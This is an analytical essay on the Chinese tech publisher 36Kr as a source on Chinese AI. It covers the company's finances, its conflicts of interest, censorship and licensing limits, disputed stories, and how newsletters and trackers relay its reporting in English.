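# 36Kr as a Source on Chinese AI for Western Analysts and Newsletters

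## What 36Kr is and how it gets access to founders and investors

36Kr (36氪) is a Beijing-based company that publishes technology and business news. It also sells advertising, marketing and investor services, often to the companies and funds it covers. Its shares have traded on Nasdaq since November 2019. Foreign readers who follow Chinese AI mostly know it through translations, especially of two interviews with Liang Wenfeng, founder of the AI lab DeepSeek, published under 36Kr's Waves brand.

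36Kr grew out of a blog about apps and gadgets that Liu Chengcheng started as a student at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications. By late 2010, nineteen writers were contributing regularly. Wang Xiao, a co-founder of the search company Baidu, met Liu at an alumni party and offered him 300,000 yuan, which Liu eventually took. The website 36kr.com opened that December. The name refers to Superman's home planet, Krypton, which shares its name with element number 36.

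36Kr has run a deal-finding business alongside its news site for nearly its whole life. In July 2011 it opened 36tr, a database of startup projects that only a few selected investors could search, and added more than 1,000 projects to it during 2012. It then launched a startup incubator in 2014 (later a co-working business, which it spun off), a platform to match entrepreneurs with investors in 2015, and a subscription database on venture capital and private equity in 2016.

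36Kr is a small company despite its reach. According to its *Form 20-F* for 2025, the annual report that foreign companies listed in the US file with the securities regulator, revenue was RMB227.9 million (US$32.6 million), a third less than in 2023. Net income was RMB11.4 million, after a loss of RMB140.8 million in 2024. Revenue for the first half of 2026 was RMB124.6 million, up 33.7% from the same period of 2025 (36Kr, 2026).

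| Revenue, RMB million | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online advertising | 238.7 | 180.6 | 179.7 | 103.5 |
| Marketing, events, consulting | 67.3 | 32.8 | 33.2 | 15.3 |
| Subscriptions | 34.2 | 17.6 | 15.1 | 5.8 |
| Total | 340.2 | 231.1 | 227.9 | 124.6 |

Advertising brought in 79% of 36Kr's revenue in 2025. Subscriptions, which it now sells mainly to investment firms, brought in under 7%, so almost none of its revenue comes from ordinary readers.

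The workforce shrank along with revenue, from 481 people at the end of 2023 to 295 at the end of 2025. Of the 295, 126 work in sales and marketing and 100 in content and operations. Only 42 are writers, one for every three people in sales and marketing.

### Many kinds of text under one name

36Kr published 165,452 pieces of content in 2025. If its 42 writers had produced them all, each would have averaged almost eleven a day, weekends included. Most of this content must therefore be either much lighter than a reported article or someone else's work. 36Kr doesn't separate in-house from outside pieces in its count, but it reports more than 2,262 outside content providers (other media, research institutions and individual commentators). Output has risen 29% since 2023, while the staff has fallen by 39%. The company also uses generative AI for images, video, script editing and data collection.

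English-language writers cite all of this as "36Kr". Readers who don't know Chinese can match the characters in the column or account name to help identify the source.

| Name on the page | What it carries | Is "36Kr reported" fair? |
|---|---|---|
| In-depth Kr (深氪) | Long business analysis | Yes |
| Waves (暗涌) | Investors, funds, flows of capital, interviews | Yes, and better with the name Waves |
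| The Emergence of Intelligence (智能涌现) | The AI industry | Yes, and better with the account's name |
| Hardcore (硬氪) | Hardware-heavy technology, Chinese firms going abroad | Yes |
| Flash Updates (快讯) | Short news items | Only after a look at where the news came from |
| A Kr-uarter Past Eight (八点一氪) | Morning digest of the past 24 hours | Same caution |
| Contributor article | Anything an outside account or outlet has written | No: cite the outside author |

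Waves, The Emergence of Intelligence and Hardcore are official accounts (publishing channels) on the Chinese app WeChat, so a piece may appear both there and on 36kr.com.

36Kr promises to specify the source of contributor articles. The usual wording is 36氪经授权发布, roughly "36Kr publishes this with authorisation", next to the name of the account that supplied the text. 36Kr also has the right to select and edit submissions, so the published wording may differ from the original.

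The DeepSeek interviews are clearly 36Kr's own journalism, since they carry the Waves name and credit Liu Jing and Yu Lili. Other items are harder to classify. In mid-2026, PulseAugur's *36Kr*, a machine-generated English tracker of the company's output, listed an item with a headline stating that Anthropic, the American AI company, had reportedly halted AI research. The summary describes the reasons as unclear, then moves straight on to the price of Bitcoin. Such a jump is usually found in news digests rather than reported articles, so the item looks like a line or two from a market roundup that the software turned into a separate story. An analyst who wrote "36Kr reports that Anthropic has halted research" would be presenting a brief digest item as an investigation.

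Waves, which English texts also call An Yong, Anyong or DarkWaves, focuses more on finance than its fame abroad suggests. 36Kr describes it as an account for investors, covering investment features, profiles of investment institutions and the movement of capital. AI founders are suitable interview subjects because these readers might invest in them or might already have missed the chance.

### What each side gets from talking

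Founders of young companies want money, staff and customers, while investors want to hear about promising companies before their rivals do. 36Kr is useful to both, which is a large part of why its reporters have access to them.

36Kr tells shareholders that it takes special pride in finding startups and in its ability to "introduce them to the investment community". Its favourite example is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, which it says it was the first to cover, in January 2013. On its English profile page, 36Kr also claims to have published the first articles on the ride-hailing company DiDi and the food-delivery company Ele.me. A founder who got an early article when nobody else was interested has some reason to talk to 36Kr years later, and younger founders know about that early coverage.

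Besides covering companies, 36Kr runs conferences, including a summit called WISE, and publishes rankings such as "36 under 36". Investment firms that subscribe get profile pages, priority at events and referrals to companies that might suit them. In principle, a startup can get a news story, a speaking slot and a meeting with a fund, all through 36Kr.

Two more entries in the PulseAugur listing show how 36Kr gets access to AI companies, though only through software summaries. One describes a gathering 36Kr held in Beijing for AI startups whose founders were born after 2000, with speakers from firms such as RoboParty. 36Kr then ran an article about the founders. The other entry covers Zhiwei Chuangxin, a startup that automates the checking of chip designs. It gives the size of the funding round as "tens of millions" of yuan and repeats the company's aim of making development more than ten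 times as efficient. This is useful to an outside analyst because such a small company might otherwise get no coverage in English. But the startup would want future investors to read both the funding figure and the efficiency aim.

Personal ties also help 36Kr get access. Feng Dagang, the chief executive, worked as a journalist, co-founded a business magazine and then spent four years as an investment manager at Matrix Partners China, whose parent brand is among 36Kr's early backers. The chief content officer, Li Yang, came from the magazine Feng co-founded.

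36Kr wrote most of this account for shareholders and customers, so it had an incentive to make its network sound valuable. Still, the incentives it describes are believable, and they suggest that founders will talk around a funding round, a hiring drive or a product launch. Companies that need none of these have less reason to take part. DeepSeek fits this pattern less neatly. Its founder's hedge fund, High-Flyer, funded it, so outside money was not the obvious motive for talking, though recruiting may have been.

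### Who pays, and who owns

The arrangement that gives 36Kr access also creates conflicts of interest, the most visible being that it covers its own clients. The profile page names Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei as clients, which all develop AI models, along with more than 200 Chinese investment institutions, including Sequoia Capital, IDG Capital and Qiming Venture Partners. The list dates from about 2024, covers fourteen years of business and doesn't distinguish a firm that bought one conference booth long ago from one with a large current contract. 36Kr also announced a partnership in June 2024 with SenseTime, another AI company it covers.

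Advertising revenue rose 38.9% in the first half of 2026, which 36Kr attributed primarily to "surging demand from the AI sector". Advertising supplied about 92% of the company's growth in those months. AI advertising also carried higher margins, which helped turn a loss of RMB4.8 million into a profit of RMB15.4 million. 36Kr therefore owes its return to profit partly to the industry that foreign readers most want it to explain.

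36Kr did not name these AI advertisers. Its number of advertising customers rose from 226 to 407 in a year while their average spending fell from RMB329,700 to RMB254,400, as one would expect if many smaller companies had joined. An advertiser has less leverage over 36Kr when it is one of many small ones than when it is one of a few large ones, though some of the 407 could still be very large.

These customers can buy banners, pop-ups and full-screen displays, which are easy to tell apart from journalism, but they can also buy embedded advertisements. 36Kr helps clients produce their advertising before posting it on the platform, and a separate team sells marketing plans and public relations. PulseAugur also lists a May 2026 launch called "AI Seeking Reports", meant to help early-stage projects gain visibility. The listing gives no price, and 36Kr did not mention the product in its August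 results, so it could equally be a free submission form or a paid service.

Investors can pay for exposure more directly, through an institutional subscription. 36Kr tells shareholders that "we enhance the exposure of our institutional subscribers and their investment portfolios" on the platform. This is especially awkward for Waves, which mainly profiles investment firms, because readers can't tell from a flattering profile alone whether the firm subscribes. But the sums are modest and falling. 36Kr had 231 institutional subscribers in 2024, 125 in 2025 and 84 in the first half of 2026. In 2025 they paid an average of RMB120,800 each. If money influences 36Kr's coverage, the pressure is now more likely to come from AI advertisers than from venture funds.

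36Kr is also an investor. It held RMB82.9 million of long-term investments at the end of 2025, more than a quarter of its total assets, and over two years it put almost RMB9 million into a venture capital partnership in Wenzhou. One of its independent directors, Hendrick Sin, is the founding partner of a venture capital firm that focuses on Chinese technology, and he controls an entity that holds 7.4% of 36Kr's shares. Feng sits on the boards of several private companies. These ties are not unusual for a Chinese technology company, but a newspaper editor would want to know about them before assigning a story.

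Feng controls the company. His special shares alone carry 74.1% of the votes, and an agreement with Liu, the founder, takes the total to about 89%. Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, held 15.1% until it sold its stake in March 2022.

A much smaller holding may matter more. Chinese law restricts foreign investment in such internet services, so the Nasdaq-listed company owns no shares in the Beijing firm that runs the business and instead controls it through contracts. In November 2022, Beijing Cultural Investment Development Group Asset Management bought 1% of that firm for RMB32,492, less than US$5,000. The buyer gained the right to appoint a director, and it keeps its own vote because it is not a party to the control contracts. Its name suggests a link to Beijing Cultural Investment Development Group, which belongs to the city government, according to a Zhitong Finance report on the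 group's transfer from one municipal body to another. The South China Morning Post described a similar arrangement at the video app Kuaishou, where a Beijing broadcaster took a small stake and the company appointed a new director the same day.

Despite these ties, 36Kr says its writers choose topics, do the research and write independently, "to ensure the objectivity of our content". It also says users should be able to quickly tell objective content from advertisements. These principles are sensible, but as written, neither comes with a rule that an outsider could check, such as a fixed label for paid articles or a duty to disclose when a story's subject is a client.

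The figures show that 36Kr has a motive for soft coverage, but not that any client ever changed a story. Testing that would mean comparing 36Kr's coverage of its advertisers with its coverage of similar companies that do not advertise, and 36Kr publishes too little of its client list to do this easily.

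## What censorship removes and how accurate the reporting is

36Kr has no licence to publish news online and says it is not eligible to apply for one. Regulators can order it to stop publishing, which is a stronger threat than pressure from advertisers for favourable coverage.

DigiChina's *Internet News Information Service Management Regulations* (2017) is an English translation of China's main rules on online news, which took effect in June 2017. The rules define news as reports and comment on politics, the economy, military matters, foreign affairs and other public affairs, and on sudden incidents. Anyone who offers news to the public, whether through a website, an app or a WeChat account, needs a licence from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Only official news organisations, the companies they control and bodies under the news or propaganda authorities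 can get a licence to gather news, and private capital may not enter newsgathering.

36Kr is privately controlled and writes about the economy every day. It tells shareholders that regulators could count much of its content, from short market items to interviews, as news, and that it may then have no right to gather or edit that content. According to its Chinese legal adviser, a news licence also requires a state-owned shareholder. A firm apparently linked to the Beijing city government bought a 1% stake in 2022, but that has evidently not been enough for 36Kr to get the licence. 36Kr may need two other licences that it doesn't have.

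| Licence | Main obstacle for 36Kr | What the authorities can do |
|---|---|---|
| Internet news | Newsgathering is closed to private companies | Stop the service; fine of RMB10,000 to 30,000 |
| Online audio and video | Open only to state-owned or state-controlled companies | Fine of up to RMB30,000; in severe cases stop transmission, seize equipment and fine up to twice the investment |
| Internet publishing | Too few staff with publishing qualifications | Close the platform; fine of five to ten times the revenue involved, if that is RMB10,000 or more |

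No authority has yet told 36Kr to get the publishing licence. The maximum fine over the news licence is RMB30,000, or about seventy minutes of 36Kr's 2025 revenue. A suspension would hurt 36Kr far more, and regulators have ordered several at other companies.

In July 2016 the CAC's Beijing office closed columns at four large commercial portals, Sina, Sohu, NetEase and iFeng, for producing original news, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Chinese news columns shut down for producing their own news stories* (2016). The order also covered the columns' apps and WeChat accounts. In December 2017 the same office made ByteDance's news app Toutiao stop updating six channels for 24 hours because of pornographic content and the lack of a news licence, according to Caixin Global's *Toutiao, Phoenix News Punished for Allegedly Spreading Porn* (2017). An American listing offers little protection. Gan's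 *China shuts down American-listed news site Phoenix New Media over ‘illegal’ coverage* reports that the CAC suspended the company's main site for breaking rules on rewriting headlines and sharing news.

36Kr said in April 2026 that it had received no warning and no material penalty for lacking the news licence. Small fines might not count as "material", and the statement doesn't cover orders to take down individual articles. There appears to be no public record of any penalty or removal order involving 36Kr. The version to quote is 36Kr's *Form 20-F/A* (2026), a May amendment that restates all the company's risk factors.

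### Deleting and reprinting

36Kr must delete content prohibited by law, including loosely defined categories such as content that harms China's "national dignity" or that officials consider "socially destabilizing". Software and staff screen what appears on the site, and regulators can still order 36Kr to remove content. Since May 2023, every online advertisement has had to carry the word "Advertisement" (广告), which even readers who don't know Chinese can look for. Regulators can also order a published correction of a misleading advertisement.

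36Kr also distributes its articles through WeChat, Weibo, Toutiao and other platforms, which have to police their own content. An article may therefore disappear from WeChat but stay on 36kr.com. Analysts who cite a sensitive article should save a copy, and its disappearance wouldn't mean it was wrong.

The rules on reprinting suit 36Kr's business especially badly. Sites may republish news only from a list of approved sources, which rules out foreign media and WeChat accounts, according to China Media Project. Its *Guidance of Public Opinion* counts 1,456 outlets on the August 2025 list and describes them as government-run. 36Kr has more than 2,262 outside content providers, so even if every approved outlet supplied it with articles, some 800 of its providers would still be off the list. 36Kr's model can only work if regulators treat most business and technology writing as something other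 than news.

A publication can lose its place on the list. Lingua Sinica's *Whitelist Wipeout* recounts that Sanlian Life Weekly, a respected magazine, was dropped in 2025 after reporting on flooding in Beijing and on cross-regional arrests. Both stories disappeared from Chinese platforms. The business news outlet Caixin lost its place in 2021. 36Kr's editors therefore have good reason to keep politics out of a business story even when nobody has told them to.

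### One article in two versions

The clearest example of 36Kr's political editing is its much shorter Chinese translation of a 2025 article about AI companions. Zilan Qian, a fellow at the Oxford China Policy Lab, wrote the original for ChinaTalk, an English-language newsletter on China and technology. ChinaTalk's *The WeChat AI Field Guide* later included Qian's own list of what the translation left out.

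*Why America Builds AI Girlfriends and China Makes AI Boyfriends* draws on a survey of 110 companion platforms. In it, Qian asks why the leading English-language products offer girlfriends to young men, while Chinese ones mostly offer boyfriends to adult women. Much of her answer concerns users and product design, but part concerns the Chinese state.

| Qian's original | 36Kr's version, by her account | Could length explain it? |
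|---|---|---|
| US regulators worry about children using companions; a Chinese framework lists emotional dependence, followed by threats to the social order, including "views on childbirth" | Gone, with a new introduction by the translators | Yes |
| Falling births give Beijing a motive to regulate AI boyfriends; the government coined "leftover women" for educated, unmarried women | Section gone; the stigma remains, but not who created it | Only in part |
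| Talkie, a Chinese company's app, vanished from the US app store for a time; Qian calls it potentially "a more powerful TikTok" | Gone | Yes, it is a separate section |
| How apps charge for explicit images | Reduced to one general sentence | Yes, though China also bans pornography |
| "Great Firewall", China's system for blocking foreign websites | "Great Wall" | No |

Qian's guess is that the translator cut partly for political reasons and partly because the article was too long. The second reason deserves weight, since the original is long and a Chinese business reader might not miss the section on Talkie. But replacing 防火墙 (firewall) with 长城 (Great Wall) saves one character. It also turns a reference to internet censorship into a reference to a monument. (Qian quotes her phrase as "inside the Great Firewall"; in the English article it is "On the other side of the Great Firewall".)

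The omission about "leftover women" matters more. According to the original, the government had invented the label to push educated women into marriage and was now offering parents about $1,500 per child. The Chinese version leaves this out, so its readers would mistake the stigma for ordinary social prejudice, even if every remaining sentence were true.

Qian's list of cuts doesn't include the passage on Zhumengdao, a companion app that had sent sexual messages to users who said they were ten years old. Shanghai's internet regulator summoned the app's makers in June 2025. If 36Kr kept this passage, its readers learned how the regulator responded to an obvious wrong, but not about the state's less flattering motive for watching the industry.

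This is one article, and an unusually political one for 36Kr, so it doesn't show how often such cuts happen. It is also unclear whether anyone outside 36Kr asked for them. The cuts were discovered only because an uncensored English original existed. When 36Kr's own reporters leave something out, there is usually no other version to compare with.

### Which AI subjects are likely to be thin

The rules and the Qian case suggest that 36Kr will be weakest on why regulators act. Its coverage of military uses of AI should also be thin, because the legal definition of news includes military affairs and some reports on national security need official permission. 36Kr probably also lacks reporting on how companies evade American chip controls, partly because a company that described how it got restricted chips would risk American penalties. Its executives would keep quiet even if China had no censorship.

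Chip controls are not a taboo subject. In a 2024 interview with Waves, Liang Wenfeng named the embargo on advanced chips as DeepSeek's real problem. But comparisons with America can still be censored. Coco Feng reported in *Tencent censors article on China’s widening tech gap with US* that Tencent had removed a piece by one of its own researchers from the web and WeChat. A founder who complains about a foreign embargo runs less risk than a researcher who shows China falling behind during a government crackdown on the country's technology companies.

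Coverage of funding, prices, staff moves and rivalry between companies should be much freer, and the 36Kr articles that foreign writers pick out mostly fit that expectation. ChinaTalk recommends one on the supply chains behind Chinese hardware startups and another on Wang Laichun, whose company Luxshare is to build OpenAI's first consumer device. Craigie (2026) cites a survey that 36Kr carried in April 2026 on how young Chinese people see and use AI-powered social media. The survey came from the Tencent Research Institute, not 36Kr's reporters. Its publication shows that AI and private life is an acceptable subject when the focus is on users.

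Other Chinese outlets show a similar pattern. *Around the Horn (26th episode)*, a July 2026 issue of ChinAI, Jeffrey Ding's newsletter of translated Chinese writing on AI, summarised ten recent articles, none of them from 36Kr. Four were critical pieces about talent, prices, failing products or corporate rivalry. One reported that ByteDance's chatbot Doubao had lost 6 million monthly users after introducing a paid tier, and another that buyers return nearly 30% of some companion robots. Two more criticised American AI companies. None of the ten was about Chinese military AI or smuggled chips. Ding chooses articles that interest him, so his selection is weak evidence of how often Chinese media cover a subject, but it shows that they can publish bad news about Chinese AI companies.

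Censorship also limits business news. The Center for International Media Assistance (CIMA) describes how Xi Jinping's government restrained economic reporting that it feared would cause market panic or criticism of policy. Reporting one startup's layoffs is probably safe, but blaming government policy for layoffs across the industry might not be.

### Where 36Kr's reporting has been disputed

36Kr should be free to report on staff moves, but 01.AI, the AI startup founded by Kai-Fu Lee, publicly denied one such story. According to TechNode's *01.AI refutes rumors of selling teams to Alibaba* (2025), 36Kr reported that in mid-December 2024 the company had laid off its infrastructure team and everyone working on pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. 36Kr also reported that by the end of the month, Alibaba's model team had made offers to the pre-training staff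 and Alibaba Cloud had made offers to the infrastructure team.

Lee called the rumours about 01.AI completely false. He said the company's 2024 revenue had passed RMB100 million and that he expected it to grow several times over in 2025.

Lee's statement and 36Kr's report don't necessarily contradict each other. The rumours TechNode describes were that 01.AI was disbanding and had sold the teams to Alibaba. A company can lay people off and see a larger one hire them without selling anything, so Lee could have been right about the sale and 36Kr right about the layoffs. The revenue figure doesn't help to decide, and Lee had customers and investors to reassure. The story is best described as disputed, but an analyst who saw only TechNode's headline would probably have recorded it as a 36Kr error. Better evidence would be where the engineers went to work and whether 01.AI pre-trained another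 large model.

The exclusives that 36Kr got right are harder to document. A company may deny a story it objects to, but it has little reason to announce that a reporter was correct, and later articles tend to repeat the information without saying who reported it first. No widely known study has checked how 36Kr's AI exclusives turned out, and one disputed story is not enough to estimate an error rate. A useful study would collect a year of articles that 36Kr labelled 独家 (exclusive) and compare each claim with later filings and announcements. It would have to exclude contributor articles and news digests, such as the item about Anthropic halting its research.

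### The Chinese-chips claim

Ding also warned in his July 2026 round-up that outlets had spread misinformation that the latest models from DeepSeek and Zhipu, another Chinese AI developer, were trained entirely on Chinese chips. "That's just not true," he wrote. The claim matters abroad because, if it were true, American export controls would be doing much less to hold back China's leading labs.

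Ding named no outlet, so his remark is not evidence against 36Kr, which may or may not have carried the claim. He gave no evidence of his own in the round-up. The remark introduces an article by the Chinese technology site Leiphone about LongCat-2.0, a model from the delivery company Meituan. Ding describes LongCat-2.0 as the first model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to be trained entirely on Chinese chips, and says it used 50,000 of them.

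The false version could easily come from confusing training a model with running it. A developer can train on Nvidia chips and then adapt the finished model to run on Chinese ones, and a hurried writer may shorten this to "built on Chinese chips". In Chinese, 训练 means training, 推理 means inference (running the model), and 适配 means adapting it to particular hardware. A 36Kr item that uses only the last two does not support a claim about training. If it uses 训练, readers can then check whether the writer meant all of the training or one stage of it, and whether the information came from the developer, a chip supplier or an outside account.

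## How 36Kr articles reach English-language readers

Most English-language readers never open the Chinese text of a 36Kr article. They rely on intermediaries, such as newsletter writers, research groups, English-language partner sites and newspapers, to select and translate articles. What these intermediaries publish ranges from a complete translation with notes to a single clause. Readers who want to check whether an article used 训练 (training) or 推理 (inference) need the Chinese text.

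### ChinAI: full translations, but not of 36Kr

Every seven to ten issues, Ding lists ten Chinese articles from the past week or so that interested him. Readers vote by email or in the comments for the one they want to read in full. Paying subscribers' votes count for more under the rules in ChinAI's July 2026 round-up. The ten articles come from what Ding calls his "usual sources", so an outlet he seldom reads is unlikely to make the list.

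36Kr seems to be one of those outlets. It appeared in neither ChinAI's 2025 *Around the Horn (21st episode)* nor the July 2026 list. The 2025 list had two articles from Synced, which follows machine-learning research, and one each from the AI news sites Leiphone and QbitAI. Only Leiphone and CAICT, a government think tank, appeared on both lists.

Four issues of Ding's *ChinAI Newsletter* from April and May 2026 also contain no links to 36kr.com. But one of them has eight links to WeChat, and readers can't tell from a WeChat address which account published the article, so a Waves piece could be among them. 36Kr probably appears somewhere in ChinAI's more than 360 issues, but any translation credited to it is hard to find.

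Ding may have no objection to 36Kr. His lists favour long analysis, research reports and smaller accounts, while much of 36Kr's output is company news that would be out of date by the time readers voted.

36Kr's absence is a pity, because ChinAI treats an article more carefully than a news summary can. The third item on the 2025 list, for example, covered how little money China's AI startups were making. One developer's product had tens of thousands of users and fewer than ten paying subscribers. Ding credited the article to a TMTPost account (TMTPost competes with 36Kr) "via" IT Juzi, a source on venture capital. Anyone citing a contributor article on 36Kr could use the same form, naming the outside author first and 36Kr second.

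The full version appeared two issues later in ChinAI's *The Cold Reality for Chinese AI Start-ups*. Lily Li, a recent PhD in theoretical computer science, did the translation rather than Ding. According to the introduction, the reporters had interviewed twelve developers, five community moderators and seven investors. Li then set out the main findings, including that Chinese consumers and businesses were reluctant to pay for AI software. The video tool Kling AI earned 70% of its $100 million annual revenue abroad.

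A reader then noticed a large error. The article put Chinese AI funding in the first half of 2025 at 597 billion yuan, or $82 billion. According to the reader, the article's own source, the data firm CB Insights, gave $1.9 billion, about 43 times less. The reader also checked the Chinese original and found that Li had translated it correctly, so the error was already there. The reader could catch it only because Li had kept the detail. A one-line summary might have repeated the figure without its source, or left it out, hiding a reason to distrust the article.

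### ChinaTalk: praise for 36Kr, and a way to read it directly

ChinaTalk rates 36Kr more highly than Ding's choices suggest. In its guide to following AI on WeChat, ChinaTalk credits the company with "some of the best original Chinese-language reporting on technology as a business" and recommends it to analysts for its understanding of how technology, Chinese society and the economy affect one another.

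| Outlet | ChinaTalk's comparison | Main strength, according to ChinaTalk |
|---|---|---|
| 36Kr | TechCrunch | Technology as a business |
| TMTPost | None | Entrepreneurs and large technology companies |
| LatePost | The Information | Exclusive founder interviews and inside scoops |
| GeekPark | The Verge and Wired | Long original reporting with insider access |
| Synced | None | Machine-learning research |
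| AI Era | None | News and accessible explanations, with little original reporting |

The guide groups these outlets by type and doesn't rank them. It oddly lists LatePost, a newsroom, under "Influencers". Several contributors wrote the entries, so comparing their superlatives wouldn't tell us much. Based on the descriptions, LatePost seems the better first source for what happened inside a lab, and 36Kr for how a company makes its money. But Waves is also strong on founder interviews, and ChinaTalk itself translated the 2024 Waves interview with Liang Wenfeng.

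ChinaTalk also published a translation of TMTPost's 2024 interview with Wang Xingxing, who runs the robot maker Unitree. Translations like these include the interviewer's questions, so foreign readers can more easily see what a founder volunteered and what the interviewer had to press for. But they cover a tiny part of what Chinese outlets publish, and editors choose the most interesting conversations to translate. A reader who knew 36Kr only through translations like these would overestimate the quality of its ordinary output.

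The guide also describes WeChat's "Translate Full Text" option, which appears at the top of every official account article and lets people who don't read Chinese follow Waves or The Emergence of Intelligence without an intermediary. ChinaTalk considers the translations mediocre compared with ChatGPT's. These readers can choose their own articles and see them the day they appear, but nobody explains who the author is or warns them when a company paid for the conference where an interview took place. WeChat also often restricts comments, which prevents the kind of correction that ChinAI's reader supplied.

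Numbers need particular care in machine translation. Chinese articles give large sums in 亿 (100 million), so translating 亿 as "billion" overstates a funding round tenfold.

### Scout: one sentence per article

Scout covers far more articles than either newsletter but includes much less of each one. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of CSET at Georgetown University, launched Scout in September 2023. ETO says CSET's data and analysis teams maintain it. ETO created Scout partly because many leading Chinese technology outlets were virtually unknown abroad, as its *Introducing Scout* explained.

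Scout takes articles from selected Chinese outlets, tags them by topic and summarises them in English, usually in one sentence. Subscribers can get daily, weekly or monthly email digests, according to ETO's *Documentation*. Every month or two, the editors publish a list of their favourite items, with the outlet and date after each. Readers can use these lists to measure how much the editors rely on 36Kr.

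| Period of editors' picks | All items | From 36Kr | From EEFocus |
|---|---|---|---|
| March to December 2024 (volumes 10, 12–18) | 126 | 42 (33%) | 4 (3%) |
| January to October 2025 (volumes 20–25) | 118 | 14 (12%) | 24 (20%) |
| October 2025 to July 2026 (volumes 26–29) | 117 | 3 (3%) | 45 (38%) |

36Kr supplied a third of ETO's picks in 2024 but almost none by 2026. ETO's *Big wins for Qwen and open-source* (2026) and *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026) each had 29 items, none of them from 36Kr. The count leaves out volumes 11 and 19, but including them could hardly reverse such a steep fall.

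The picks are a sample of Scout's entries. If the entry numbers have no gaps, Scout added more than 3,000 articles over these 28 months, and the 361 picks are about a ninth of them. 36Kr may still be common in the full feed. It didn't disappear from the picks for lack of material, since it published more in 2025 than in 2023.

New competitors explain part of the fall. ETO's *New research tools for Chinese science and tech*, which marked Scout's first anniversary, announced that the tool was adding sources. EEFocus, an electronics industry site, first appeared soon afterwards, in ETO's *Brain-inspired AI, surgical robots, AI in space* (2024), and now supplies more of the picks than 36Kr did at its peak. But EEFocus can't be the whole explanation, because 36Kr had already fallen to 4 of 18 items in the previous volume, *China soars in space, struggles in chips* (2024).

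The editors pick many articles on chips and government policy, but they still cover business. For the July 2026 volume, they took articles on DeepSeek's fundraising and Unitree's stock market listing from EEFocus, although 36Kr specialises in both subjects. They may now find EEFocus easier to use or more informative, but ETO doesn't seem to have given a reason for the choice.

The change has left Scout's readers with less coverage of people using AI or trying to make money from it. Many of the 36Kr items were on these subjects, which an analyst would learn little about from chip news and policy documents alone. ETO (2024) picked out an in-depth 36Kr report on "AI study rooms", tutoring centres whose use of AI was doubtful. The same volume included an estimate that China had at least 305 large language models, of which only 45% had completed the licensing process. Later that year, ETO's *AI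 accelerates Chinese R&D, frustrates job hunters* (2024) featured graduates struggling with AI job interviews at banks.

### What a one-sentence summary leaves out

The author's identity is usually the first detail lost when 36Kr articles reach English-language readers. Scout labels an item "36kr" whether a staff reporter wrote it or 36Kr republished it. The summaries sometimes indicate who wrote the original. ETO (2024) attributes a recap of Shanghai's main AI conference to "a netizen commentator", and ETO's *DeepSeek energizes China's chipmakers* (2025) includes a netizen's complaint that DeepSeek was polluting the Chinese internet with hallucinated information. Both were probably contributor articles. Three more of the 59 items from 36Kr are by an unnamed "commentator". For the remaining 54, readers need to check the Chinese page for 36Kr's republication notice.

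A summary can also make a forecast or a rumour sound settled. ETO's *OpenClaw takes China by storm* (2026) summarises two items 36Kr published on 15 March 2026. According to the first summary, the AI startup Moonshot is raising $1 billion at a valuation of $18 billion before the new money. According to the second, DeepSeek "will launch" its V4 model in April. Neither summary gives 36Kr's source or indicates whether the company had confirmed the information.

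The DeepSeek forecast was right. On 9 April another outlet still described V4 as a future release, and Ding published his breakdown of the release on 27 April. 36Kr therefore has at least one documented case of correctly reporting an AI company's plans several weeks ahead. This is modest evidence, since the Scout entry doesn't show whether 36Kr had the news first or whether the article was its own.

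Financial figures are especially easy to garble in so little space. In the July 2026 volume, one item reports that China's state semiconductor fund was negotiating to lead DeepSeek's "$45 billion financing round". Another, six weeks later, puts DeepSeek's funding at RMB 50 billion, or about $7 billion. The $45 billion was most likely the company's valuation. Both items came from EEFocus, and the confusion could have started in the Chinese article or in the summary. The same mistake could just as easily happen with a 36Kr story about a funding round. Anyone putting a figure from Scout into a spreadsheet should check whether it is the money raised or the company's valuation.

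English-language commentary sometimes cites a 36Kr article without naming 36Kr. In spring 2024 Zach Arnold, ETO's analytic lead, wrote a short comment for Scout on China's anxieties about its own technology. One of his two examples was an article of 22 March titled "Is electrification a trap set by the West?", in which the scientist Ouyang Minggao answered questions about electric vehicles. Arnold gave the title and date but not the outlet. The date and subject match a 36Kr item in the same volume, ETO (2024).

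Arnold wrote that the article "addressed fears" that the West had set a trap. That was a fair reading, since Ouyang would have had no reason to argue against a fear that no one held. But by then Ouyang's answers had passed through 36Kr, a one-sentence summary and Arnold's argument about Washington. Someone repeating the example from memory could easily say that Ouyang held the fear himself.

### KrASIA and 36Kr's English pages

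KrASIA, an English-language business site linked to 36Kr, is the easiest place to read 36Kr's journalism at article length. KrASIA's *36Kr English* collects the articles under that byline, including a report on AI partnerships at DingTalk, Alibaba's workplace app. Another covers a price war between Douyin and Meituan in the city of Wenzhou, the sort of local business story that foreign correspondents seldom have time for.

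The "36Kr English" byline names an organisation rather than a reporter, so an analyst should look in the article itself for the original writer and the Chinese headline, and cite both. On the byline page, 36Kr also calls itself "China's most influential business and technology network", which is not evidence of its influence.

English wording can also make an article seem more authoritative. KrASIA's *Artificial Intelligence* lists a seven-minute read on natural language processing (software that handles human language) with the summary "36Kr investigates how natural language processing is evolving in China". Most English readers would take this to mean that reporters uncovered something. The topics in the rest of the summary are technical innovation, policy support and industry needs, so the article looks like an ordinary sector overview. "36Kr's investigation found" would be a poor way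 to introduce its claims.

36Kr also publishes English pages at eu.36kr.com. If the same story appears both there and on KrASIA, the two versions count as one source because both come from the same Chinese article. Comparing them can expose a translation mistake, but it can't confirm that the reporting is true. When they differ over a number, or over whether a company has done something or only plans to, an analyst has to check the Chinese article to see which translation is right.

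### "36Kr reported"

Newspaper readers generally see the least of a 36Kr article. A news story may take one fact from a long article and add "36Kr reported" or "according to 36Kr". That phrase identifies the source of the claim but doesn't mean the newspaper checked it. The next sentence or two matter more because they may contain a comment from the company, a second source, or an admission that the newspaper could not verify the report. Several newspapers citing the same 36Kr article don't make it more reliable if none of them did its own reporting.

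A claim can change a good deal by the time it reaches an English headline. In the dispute over 01.AI, 36Kr reported on layoffs and job offers from Alibaba, but the headline at TechNode, an English-language site covering Chinese technology, was about a denied sale.

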